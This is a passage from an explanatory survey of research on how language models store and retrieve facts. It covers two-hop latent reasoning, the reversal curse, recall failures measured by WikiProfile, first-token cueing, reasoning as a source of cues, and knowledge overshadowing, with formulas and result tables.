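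The team also compared two networks that estimated how well GPT-3.5 knew an entity, which gives a better idea of the effect's size. One network received only an arbitrary label for each entity and could do little more than guess an average. The other also used the graph's links and was 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate. Gaps in a model's knowledge do seem to cluster, but information about an entity's neighbours adds fairly little to the prediction. The result also doesn't show that a model uses one entity to recall its neighbour, since text about a popular subject tends to mention its neighbours too.

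### Separate links or a map of the whole graph

A linear associative memory stores each pair separately. If it holds a → b, b → c and c → d, it has no entry connecting a to d, so getting from a to d takes three lookups. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically*, argue that networks can also store a graph by arranging the entities' vectors so that their positions reflect the whole graph.

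Their main evidence is a task on a path-star graph, which has a central node and several arms, each a chain of nodes. A model memorises the links, then is given the node at the end of an arm and has to write out the path from the centre to that node. The first step is the hard one, because every arm begins at the centre. To choose the right arm by looking up one link at a time, the model would have to trace the whole chain back from the end before writing anything.

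Models trained on the links and some of the paths could produce paths to ends they had not practised. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by the positions of the vectors. Nodes on the same arm lie close together, even if they never appeared next to each other in training. If a and d point in nearly the same direction, their dot product is close to 1, and the model can choose the right arm with a single comparison. The researchers found it hard to explain why training leads to this arrangement when storing each link separately would fit the data equally well. They trace it to a tendency of gradient-based training that also appears in Node2Vec, an older method for turning graphs into vectors.

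A language model could use both kinds of storage. The reversal curse is evidence for separate links, because closeness has no direction and a purely geometric memory should work equally well from both ends. GPT-2 XL's state for Sukarno looks more like a region of related entities, since it promoted "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta". A geometric memory might be especially prone to such confusions, because closeness indicates that two entities are related but not how. But the path-star graph has only one kind of link and cleanly separated arms. It is unclear how well a single arrangement could represent all the links of an entity such as Texas, which has hundreds of many kinds.

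### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas" names neither Texas nor Austin. A graph search would follow one link from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated entity in the middle. A model could reach the right answer by the same two steps, or by a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from the many texts that mention both.

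*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with a network whose features are easier to interpret, and traced how those features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which the model used at the same time as the route through Texas.

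To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, while the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento" with features for California, "Atlanta" with Georgia, "Victoria" with British Columbia and "Constantinople" with the Byzantine Empire, although some swaps needed stronger activation than others. A direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. The evidence is strong for this prompt, but the prompt concerns very well-known places, and the researchers report that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

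Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the same two steps in Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with Stevie Wonder as the bridge entity. They used the logit lens to check whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made Stevie Wonder more prominent in the hidden state. They then tested whether strengthening this signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him.

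For some types of relation, more than 80% of the prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step and only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity, but not comparably better at using it.

### Second steps that start too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the weak second step. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model identifies John Lennon in its early layers, at the end of "the performer of Imagine". It can look up his spouse only after that, in later layers. Each layer has its own weights, so the model can supply Yoko Ono only if one of the remaining layers holds that association.

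This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a named subject's state is usually ready after the early layers. If a state starts to represent Lennon much later than that, it may already be past the layers that would have added his attributes.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there, which gave the state another pass through the layers in between. At least one such patch produced the right answer for up to about two thirds of the questions that a model had answered wrongly. They tried many pairs of layers and looked for any that worked, so the model could not reach this accuracy by itself. The result suggests that the necessary association was often in the network, but in layers too early for the model to use.

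Writing out the reasoning removes the problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon", his name is part of the text, and the next lookup starts from the first layer with a complete cue.

### Joining facts learned separately

Allen-Zhu and Li tested two-step chains of this kind. To answer "Was Anya born in an even month?", a model must go from Anya to October, then from October to "even". Their models could name people's birth months almost perfectly. Yet after training on the answers for 10,000 people, one model reached only 75.9% accuracy on other people, where guessing would give 50%. With 50,000 people, it reached 95.3%.

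In a harder task, the model had to identify which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject, according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. After training on 50,000 people, it scored 53.9% when it answered directly, barely above guessing. A model that first wrote down the two subjects scored 99.6%, but practice with these written steps hardly improved its accuracy when it had to answer without them.

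Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no direct association between the two ends of a chain could exist. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned separately unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. This is plausibly because a familiar fact appears in so many contexts that the network stores it in several layers, including later ones, whereas brief fine-tuning on a new fact does not make the network store it more than once.

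The type of bridge entity also matters. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excluded questions that a model might answer by associating the two ends directly. The best models correctly combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

Suitable training can make such combinations easier. Ma and colleagues took their identity statements from earlier work on two-step questions, where the statements allowed models trained only on single facts to combine those facts. Zhu and colleagues trained models on the rule that a father's father is a grandfather. With new names in the prompt, accuracy stayed near zero after 50,000 training families and rose to 47.6% after 100,000, about half their models' accuracy on simple inverse relations.

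Recent large models are much better at combining well-known facts. In his January 2026 post *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent Reasoning on Natural Facts*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a strong model from late 2025, correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions without any written reasoning. GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% of the two-step questions. The failures in small models therefore do not reflect a fixed limit, but even Gemini 3 Pro missed many two-step questions when it had to answer immediately.

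### Entities introduced indirectly

When a question describes a person instead of naming them, a model has to recall two facts in sequence. To answer where the first woman in space was born, it first has to identify Valentina Tereshkova and then recall her birthplace. The first step goes from a description to a name, and the reversal curse can make this step fail if the training text put the name first. A model can have learned both facts and still answer wrongly, and the error may look like a missing birthplace. Calderon and colleagues' dataset, WikiProfile, also includes reverse questions, which help to distinguish such failures from missing facts.

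The shortened question "Of which tribe was this chief?" breaks the chain at the same point, because the prompt doesn't identify the bridge entity. If the word "chief" activates one well-known chief more strongly than the others, the second step can still return his tribe. A wrong answer would then be a correct fact about a person the user did not mean. But a wrong answer could equally be a default that comes from the relation alone, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the output.

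In conversation, the missing name often appears in an earlier sentence. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how much this indirect form of reference impairs recall. For example, a direct prompt asks for the capital of Germany, while an indirect one says that Alex has arrived in Germany and is heading to the country's political capital, then asks which city Alex is going to. They compared direct and indirect versions of 1,742 facts in five languages, using nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

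Indirect questions lowered accuracy in all five languages. The losses were largest for capitals, native languages and the locations of headquarters. Accuracy hardly fell on questions about continents, perhaps because there are few continents to choose from. The added context sometimes even improved accuracy on questions about a product's manufacturer. The larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than the smaller ones, but size made less difference in the Qwen models. Replacing invented personal names with real ones had no consistent effect.

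These prompts still contain the word "Germany", so they test whether a model can connect two sentences, not whether it can identify a country from a description. If a prompt only described the country, the model would also have to recall the country's name from its weights, which would probably cause larger losses. Part of the measured loss may also come from the scoring. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the output began with it, so a reply that opened with "Alex is going to" would have failed, although three examples in each prompt showed the expected format.

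### Which graph operations a model can perform

The comparison with a graph works best for a single step from a named subject to an attribute, in the order the training text presented them. A model needs separate training to follow the link backwards. It can take two steps in a row without written reasoning, but success depends on the facts, the model and how the model learned them. Following a link backwards and taking two steps both become much easier if the facts are in the prompt or the model writes down each intermediate answer.

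A model that answers immediately with a single name also cannot return every entity that matches a description, as a graph search can.

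## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, even though its weights store the fact that Oasis did. To measure how often this happens, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They asked 13 models these questions, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3, and collected about 4.5 million answers.

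### Encoding and knowing

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or training data of commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues define both terms by a model's answers. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like its training text. Two of the ten questions test this. In one, the model reads a Wikipedia article up to the point just before the answer and continues the sentence. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence. The text is typically about 100 words and does not contain the answer.

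A model knows a fact if it can also answer questions about it without that context. Two direct questions ask for the entity that comes later in the article, and two reverse questions ask for the one that comes earlier. Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in more natural language. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. If a grader, itself a language model, marks c answers as correct and i as incorrect, the score for question q is

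g(q) = c / (c + i)

A model encodes the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. The researchers switched off reasoning, meaning text that a model writes before its answer, for the encoding questions. They ran the knowledge questions both with and without it, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
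|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. In an August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues report that these models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. The paper's introduction gives the first range as 25% to 33%. Increasing model size mainly improved encoding. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures without reasoning rose to as much as 40%.

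### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions about it, and as known if the model passes all four of the others. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66% of them, even though all six questions were equally hard. These figures are close to the reported ones. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, which makes this effect smaller. The definitions therefore probably explain part of the gap between encoding and knowing, but not all.

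The context in the encoding questions might also let a strong model infer an answer that it never stored. For example, a hundred words about a band's early years in Manchester narrow down where it first played. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only answers that a model classified as impossible to guess from the text. The smallest Gemma model also failed to encode 85% of the facts with the same context, so the text does not simply give the answers away. But larger models are better at inference as well as storage. A stricter control would use articles about events after a model's training data ends, because any correct answers would have to come from the context.

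Even if a model does not infer the answer from the context, the context supplies many more cues than a short question. In the linear memory described earlier, each matching part of a key adds to the right answer's score. A weakly stored fact could therefore be retrieved with a hundred words of matching text but not with a bare question. A fact is "encoded" in this sense if some cue can retrieve it, even if a user's question cannot.

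### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones it had encoded. The researchers conclude that rare facts are usually present in the weights of strong models but hard to access.

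The definitions can exaggerate this contrast too. If the questions were independent, pass rates of 96% per question for popular facts and 89% for rare ones would give recall rates of about 85% and 63%, but encoding rates above 98% for both. Rare facts are clearly harder to retrieve, but a single difference in difficulty could produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

GPT-5 recalled 74% of the facts it encoded when asked reverse questions, compared with 82.9% when asked direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models scored higher on them. Calderon and colleagues therefore describe the reversal curse as a failure of recall rather than a missing link between the two entities.

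The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Once "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and check for a link to the Boardwalk club, in the direction it learned. The encoding questions also go only from the band to the club. A model that stores no association from the club back to the band could still pass both tests, which would fit the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that models store each direction separately.

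Using natural phrasing instead of the article's own words made no significant difference across 104 statistical comparisons.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

If a weak cue causes a recall failure, adding a very small cue should sometimes fix it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, by starting each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. The title refers to people who cannot produce a word they know until they hear its first sound.

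They chose this position because a model's uncertainty is highest there. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. For the invented tribe probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the entropy is about 0.83 with natural logarithms. For 40%, 33% and 27% it is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy dropped sharply after the first token of an answer, and the first token's entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average over the whole answer. Across the 16 models, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher first-token entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 60% to 85% of the time.

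On three sets of English questions, giving a model the first token of the answer as a cue corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors, and between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models. This share did not shrink as models grew. These results exclude questions with one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer pieces of the answer combined. The cue also helped in each of seven languages, but less in Russian and Arabic, where the first token is often a single letter.

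A random token in the same place lowered accuracy in every model. In further tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, but a generic opening phrase did not change it. So the benefit depends on which token the researchers supply. But these controls do not show that the model had stored the answer, because a correct first token also gives information about the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without remembering the fact.

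For each question, Sok and colleagues therefore took the model's most probable first tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, and had the model complete an answer from each. The last column of the table shows how many errors would have been corrected by choosing the best completion every time.

| Model | Right start among the model's candidates | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue | Corrected by the best candidate |
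|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 41% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 59% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

In about two fifths of the errors, the models had given the right start some probability but produced another. In the rest, the cue introduced a start that they had given very little probability, and it still often led to the right answer. The cue is most likely to act as a hint in these cases.

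### Telling recognition from a hint

The crossed-cue test compares a correct first token with an equally plausible wrong one. Sok and colleagues paired questions whose answers are of the same type, such as two cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's candidates, and matched the two tokens so that the model had given them similar probabilities. Each token was correct for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out any effect of the token itself.

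If the cue only hinted at the spelling, the model should continue both starts with about equal confidence. The researchers measured confidence by the average entropy of the tokens that followed. They also calculated how accurate a model would be if it kept whichever of the two answers it had continued more confidently.

| Model | More confident after the correct start | Accuracy with no cue | Accuracy keeping the more confident answer | Accuracy with the correct cue |
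|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

All four models favoured the correct start more often than the 50% expected by chance, but their original answers were unstable. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of the questions after the correct start and on 78% after the wrong one.

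This is fair evidence that the models often hold some information about an answer they do not produce, but it does not show that they store the complete fact. A model that had learned only that a painter was French could continue a French first name more confidently than an English one. The seven answer types in the main test are too broad to rule this out, although the preference persisted in Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers matched answers by narrower types.

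Sampled reasoning provides separate evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning 16 times for each question, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue corrects, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Both models could therefore often reach these answers without help from the answer key, though some correct attempts may have been lucky guesses.

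First-token cueing cannot serve as a remedy, because whoever supplies the token must already know the answer. Sok and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by having Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer from each of 36 first characters and choose the one it scored highest. The completions included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions. However, the method gained only about as much as beam search, a standard way of comparing several continuations, because the model usually scored its own wrong start higher than the right one. Sok and colleagues suggest that choosing better would require evidence from outside the model.

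### Answers that begin correctly

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), Yeom, Sok and colleagues measured how much probability a model gives to all the tokens that could begin a correct answer. For a question about St Basil's Cathedral, whose name has several forms, one model gave 24% to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C". These correct starts totalled 49%, but the model began with "Mos", which was the most probable single token at 31%.

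In nine instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests), 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred even though the model had assigned a combined probability of at least 20% to first tokens that begin a correct answer. This share rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families. Only about a fifth of these cases resembled the cathedral example. In the rest, the model output a correct first token and then went wrong, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith.

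A one-token cue can do little for answers that go wrong after the first token. These made up about 37% of all wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 12% from the 1B version. So the first token is a common point of failure, but in large models many answers fail later.

The 47% figure also overstates how often a model nearly gave the right answer. Probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, but the model may have been going to name Adam Levine. Errors are less ambiguous when the first token fits no correct answer, and these made up at most 10.2% of errors in any of the nine models. In these cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size in the instruction-tuned models, from 31% to 57% in Qwen, but stayed near 30% in versions without this training. Yeom and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes large models assign higher probability to the answer they choose,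 whether it is right or wrong.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model may also fail because it was never trained to answer a particular form of request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, distinguished this from weak learning of the fact. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy was trained on the facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"). The other was trained on the same statements and four more forms of each fact, including a question with its answer and "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new countries, using only statements.

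Both copies learned the new facts. Given "The capital of X is", they produced the right capital 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. After "- Capital of X:", a list entry that neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. Training four times as long on the new facts did not help the first copy.

Practice with false facts, or with facts other than capitals, also worked. Accuracy on the list entry was still 63.9% when the earlier training paired countries with the wrong capitals, and 90.0% when the training was about currencies. The copy had evidently learned a way of responding that it could apply to facts it was trained on later.

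The hidden state at the final position controls much of this difference. In the copy trained on statements, Jang and colleagues replaced the state after "- Capital of X:" with the one after "The capital of X is", and accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a prompt about another country worked almost as well, so the replacement state did not supply the capital itself. Under the three-stage account of recall, the state at the subject probably held the fact, but the state at the final position was not suited to extracting it.

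The researchers also changed this state during training, shifting it towards one produced by a different form of request while leaving the sentences about the new facts as they were. After training, accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3% without further intervention, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training.

These results seem to conflict with WikiProfile, where rewording made no difference. Assistants such as GPT-5 have answered questions in many forms during training, which may have given them practice that the small model lacked. Jang and colleagues expect larger models and instruction tuning to change the effect, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 60.3% on the list entry without intervention. Facts learned from natural text may also behave differently.

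The experiment also shows that a short prompt can fail even when it is complete. The request "X capital:" names both the subject and the relation, so a reader could answer it. The copy trained on five forms got only 22.7% of such requests right, and the copy trained on statements got none right.

### Checking an answer and producing one

The multiple-choice results in WikiProfile suggest that recognising an answer is easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked both abilities as models learned 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. At every stage, they asked the models to state the answer, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

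Verification improved before generation in every model, so for a period a model could reliably tell whether a proposed cure was correct but could not name the correct one. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

Differences between the tasks explain part of this gap. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" is right half the time, whereas one that guesses an invented name is almost never right. Verification also puts both entities in the prompt, so the model has a fuller cue and only two answers to choose from. A single association could be too weak to produce a name but strong enough to confirm it, so the result does not require separate stores for the two abilities.

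Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models began to produce the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but when asked to check them, they confirmed both as correct. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. Asking a model to check its answer may therefore fail to catch an outdated fact.

To see whether commercial models behave similarly, the researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify figures for events with little coverage. They could verify but not produce figures for events with more coverage, and could do both for events with still more. They could not do both for lottery numbers, the least covered topic, in any year. The researchers could not control what these models were trained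 on, so the results agree with the training experiments but do not confirm the cause.

### Recall as a function of size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service scored each reference on whether it existed and how accurate its details were. The researchers multiplied this score by the reference's relevance to the topic to get its quality, from 0 to 1.

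They fitted the formula to 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of about 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. With 405 billion parameters, the predictions rise to 0.81 and 0.35.

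The reasoning behind the formula resembles the earlier calculation for random keys, in which stored facts interfere less as the number of dimensions grows. Smith and colleagues assume that a fact's signal grows as a power of its frequency and that interference falls as a power of the number of parameters. The logarithm of the ratio between signal and interference is then the sum of a size term and a frequency term. The sigmoid conveniently turns this sum into a score between 0 and 1, but the theory does not require it.

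The formula explains 60% of the variation across combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within a single model family, size explains 74% to 94% of the variation, but each family has only three to six models. Training also matters, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

Models at the bottom of the curve mostly fill in templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years of publication, and Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith for every topic. Larger models could recall more obscure work. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

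The curve implies that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to improve recall of rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. The formula's published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are so far beyond the fitted range that they indicate only a rough scale.

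The results also call for caution because the study is correlational and covers only English references, which are unusually regular in form. The number of works on a topic measures both how many different facts there are to learn and how often a text repeats each one. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, although the others validated it independently and found that it never accepted an invented reference.

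The curve also predicts only what models output, not what they store. When a model gives a wrong reference, the correct one may be missing from its weights, or stored too weakly to overcome the interference. WikiProfile suggests that weak storage is a common explanation for rare facts in strong models. This finding is compatible with the curve if frequency strengthens an association and a fuller context can compensate for a weak one.

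### Reasoning as a source of cues

In WikiProfile, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, while GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Recalling these facts takes only a single step, so breaking a problem into stages cannot easily explain the gains.

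Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall facts, using models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. Reasoning improved accuracy on simple questions at least as much as on complex ones. To test whether the extra computation helps by itself, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. Using the phrase only once helped less, so length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, adding more filler beyond about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

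Filler never matched real reasoning over many attempts, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the remaining benefit to related facts that the model writes down, an effect they call factual priming. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. When the researchers removed the tenth king from the list and gave the model the rest as context, it still answered correctly with reasoning switched off. Given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

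On both sets of questions, facts extracted from the reasoning improved recall more than filler of similar length, after the researchers had removed statements that gave the answer. This fits an associative account well. Each related fact adds names and attributes to the prompt, and these can cue an association that the question alone does not retrieve.

The cues a model generates for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact in its own reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions may lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still right less often, but the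 difference was much smaller.

Even that comparison does not fully establish that false facts cause wrong answers. The researchers fitted a line predicting each question's success rate with false facts from its success rate with correct facts, and took a slope below 1 (0.84 and 0.86) as evidence that false facts do harm. But some of the success rates come from as few as ten attempts, and random variation in these estimates also lowers the slope. Inserting a false fact into otherwise correct reasoning would be a more direct test.

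When a prompt is incomplete, reasoning can also lead a model to fill in the missing detail with a guess. Asked "Of which tribe was this chief?", a model might write down Geronimo and then recall his tribe correctly, although nothing in the prompt points to him. Checking the written facts would not reveal the problem, since they could all be true.

When the question is complete, checking the facts in a model's reasoning helps a little. Gekhman and colleagues simulated keeping only the attempts whose reasoning contained factual claims, all of them true. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. They verified the claims with web search, so a model working from its weights alone could not select attempts in the same way.

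## When a more frequent association displaces the right one

A model that has stored the right answer can still give a wrong one, even when the question names both the subject and the relation. In the three-fact memory with Jordan's sport stored three times, the complete query (Messi, sport) gives basketball a score of 3 and the right answer a score of 2, which softmax converts to 71% and 26%. With "sport" alone as the query, basketball gets 84%, so adding "Messi" lowers its probability but doesn't change the answer. Storing the sport of three different basketball players once each would have the same effect, because the link between "sport" and "basketball" would be just as strong.

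More generally, suppose a prompt contains s features that two facts share and d features that belong only to the rarer fact. If the memory holds the common fact P times and the rare one once, the wrong answer scores P × s and the right one s + d. The wrong answer therefore wins whenever

P > 1 + d/s

With one shared feature and one distinguishing feature, as in the Messi query, the common fact has to be more than twice as frequent as the right one to displace it. With six shared features and one distinguishing feature, 1.2 times as frequent is enough.

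Real networks have several defences that this memory lacks. With a nonlinear layer that squares the overlaps between keys, football scores 4 and basketball still scores 3, so basketball would need more than four repetitions to outscore football. Much of the lookup also happens at the subject's position, where a relation that comes later in the prompt cannot interfere. Attention can give the distinguishing words more weight than the shared ones. Finally, this memory only counts repetitions, whereas training corrects errors. As long as a network predicts basketball for Messi, each training sentence about Messi's football raises football's score and lowers basketball's. These defences are weaker for rare facts, which are seldom repeated and get little of the network's capacity.

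### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this kind of error "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In the training text they counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein, although affirmative statements outnumbered negative ones by only 1.6 to 1. They list five such examples, which can illustrate a link with frequency but not establish one. The Einstein error could also have come from the negation in the question, since language models handle negation badly in general.

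A more exact definition comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. Two groups of true statements share some tokens. Statements in the common group add distinguishing tokens a and end in the answer A, while statements in the rare group add tokens b and end in B. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains the shared tokens and b, but the model outputs A. In terms of probabilities,

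p(answer | shared, b) ≈ p(answer | shared)

so the model treats a complete prompt much like an incomplete one. In one of their examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un, as if the word "singer" were missing. The rarer fact need not be obscure. It only has to share most of its cue with something more frequent.

### A law for the error rate

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues divide the rate at which a model gives the common answer to the rare prompt by the rate at which it gives that answer where it is right:

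R = p(A | shared, b) / p(A | shared, a)

They relate R to three variables. P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. L is the length of the shared and distinguishing tokens together, divided by the length of the distinguishing tokens alone. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has six shared words and one distinguishing word, so L is 7. S is the number of parameters in the model. When two of the variables stay fixed, R rises with the logarithm of the third:

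R = α log(P / P₀), R = β log(L / L₀), R = γ log(S / S₀)

where the Greek letters and the values with a zero are fitted constants. Going from a ratio of 5 to 10 should therefore add as many percentage points as going from 50 to 100.

The researchers fitted these lines to models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on strings of random tokens. Random strings let them set P and L exactly, because no statement has a paraphrase elsewhere in the data. P ranged from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on invented facts in ordinary English and used the lines to predict the error rates. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true value, which is 4 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

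Fine-tuning results from the 2024 study show roughly how large the effect is. The models learned invented facts about when or where an event happened, with 10 or 100 common statements for every rare one. The figures are values of R in per cent.

| Model | Time, 10:1 | Time, 100:1 | Place, 10:1 | Place, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.7 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6 | 59.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
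| GPT-J 6B | 24.0 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 76.0 |
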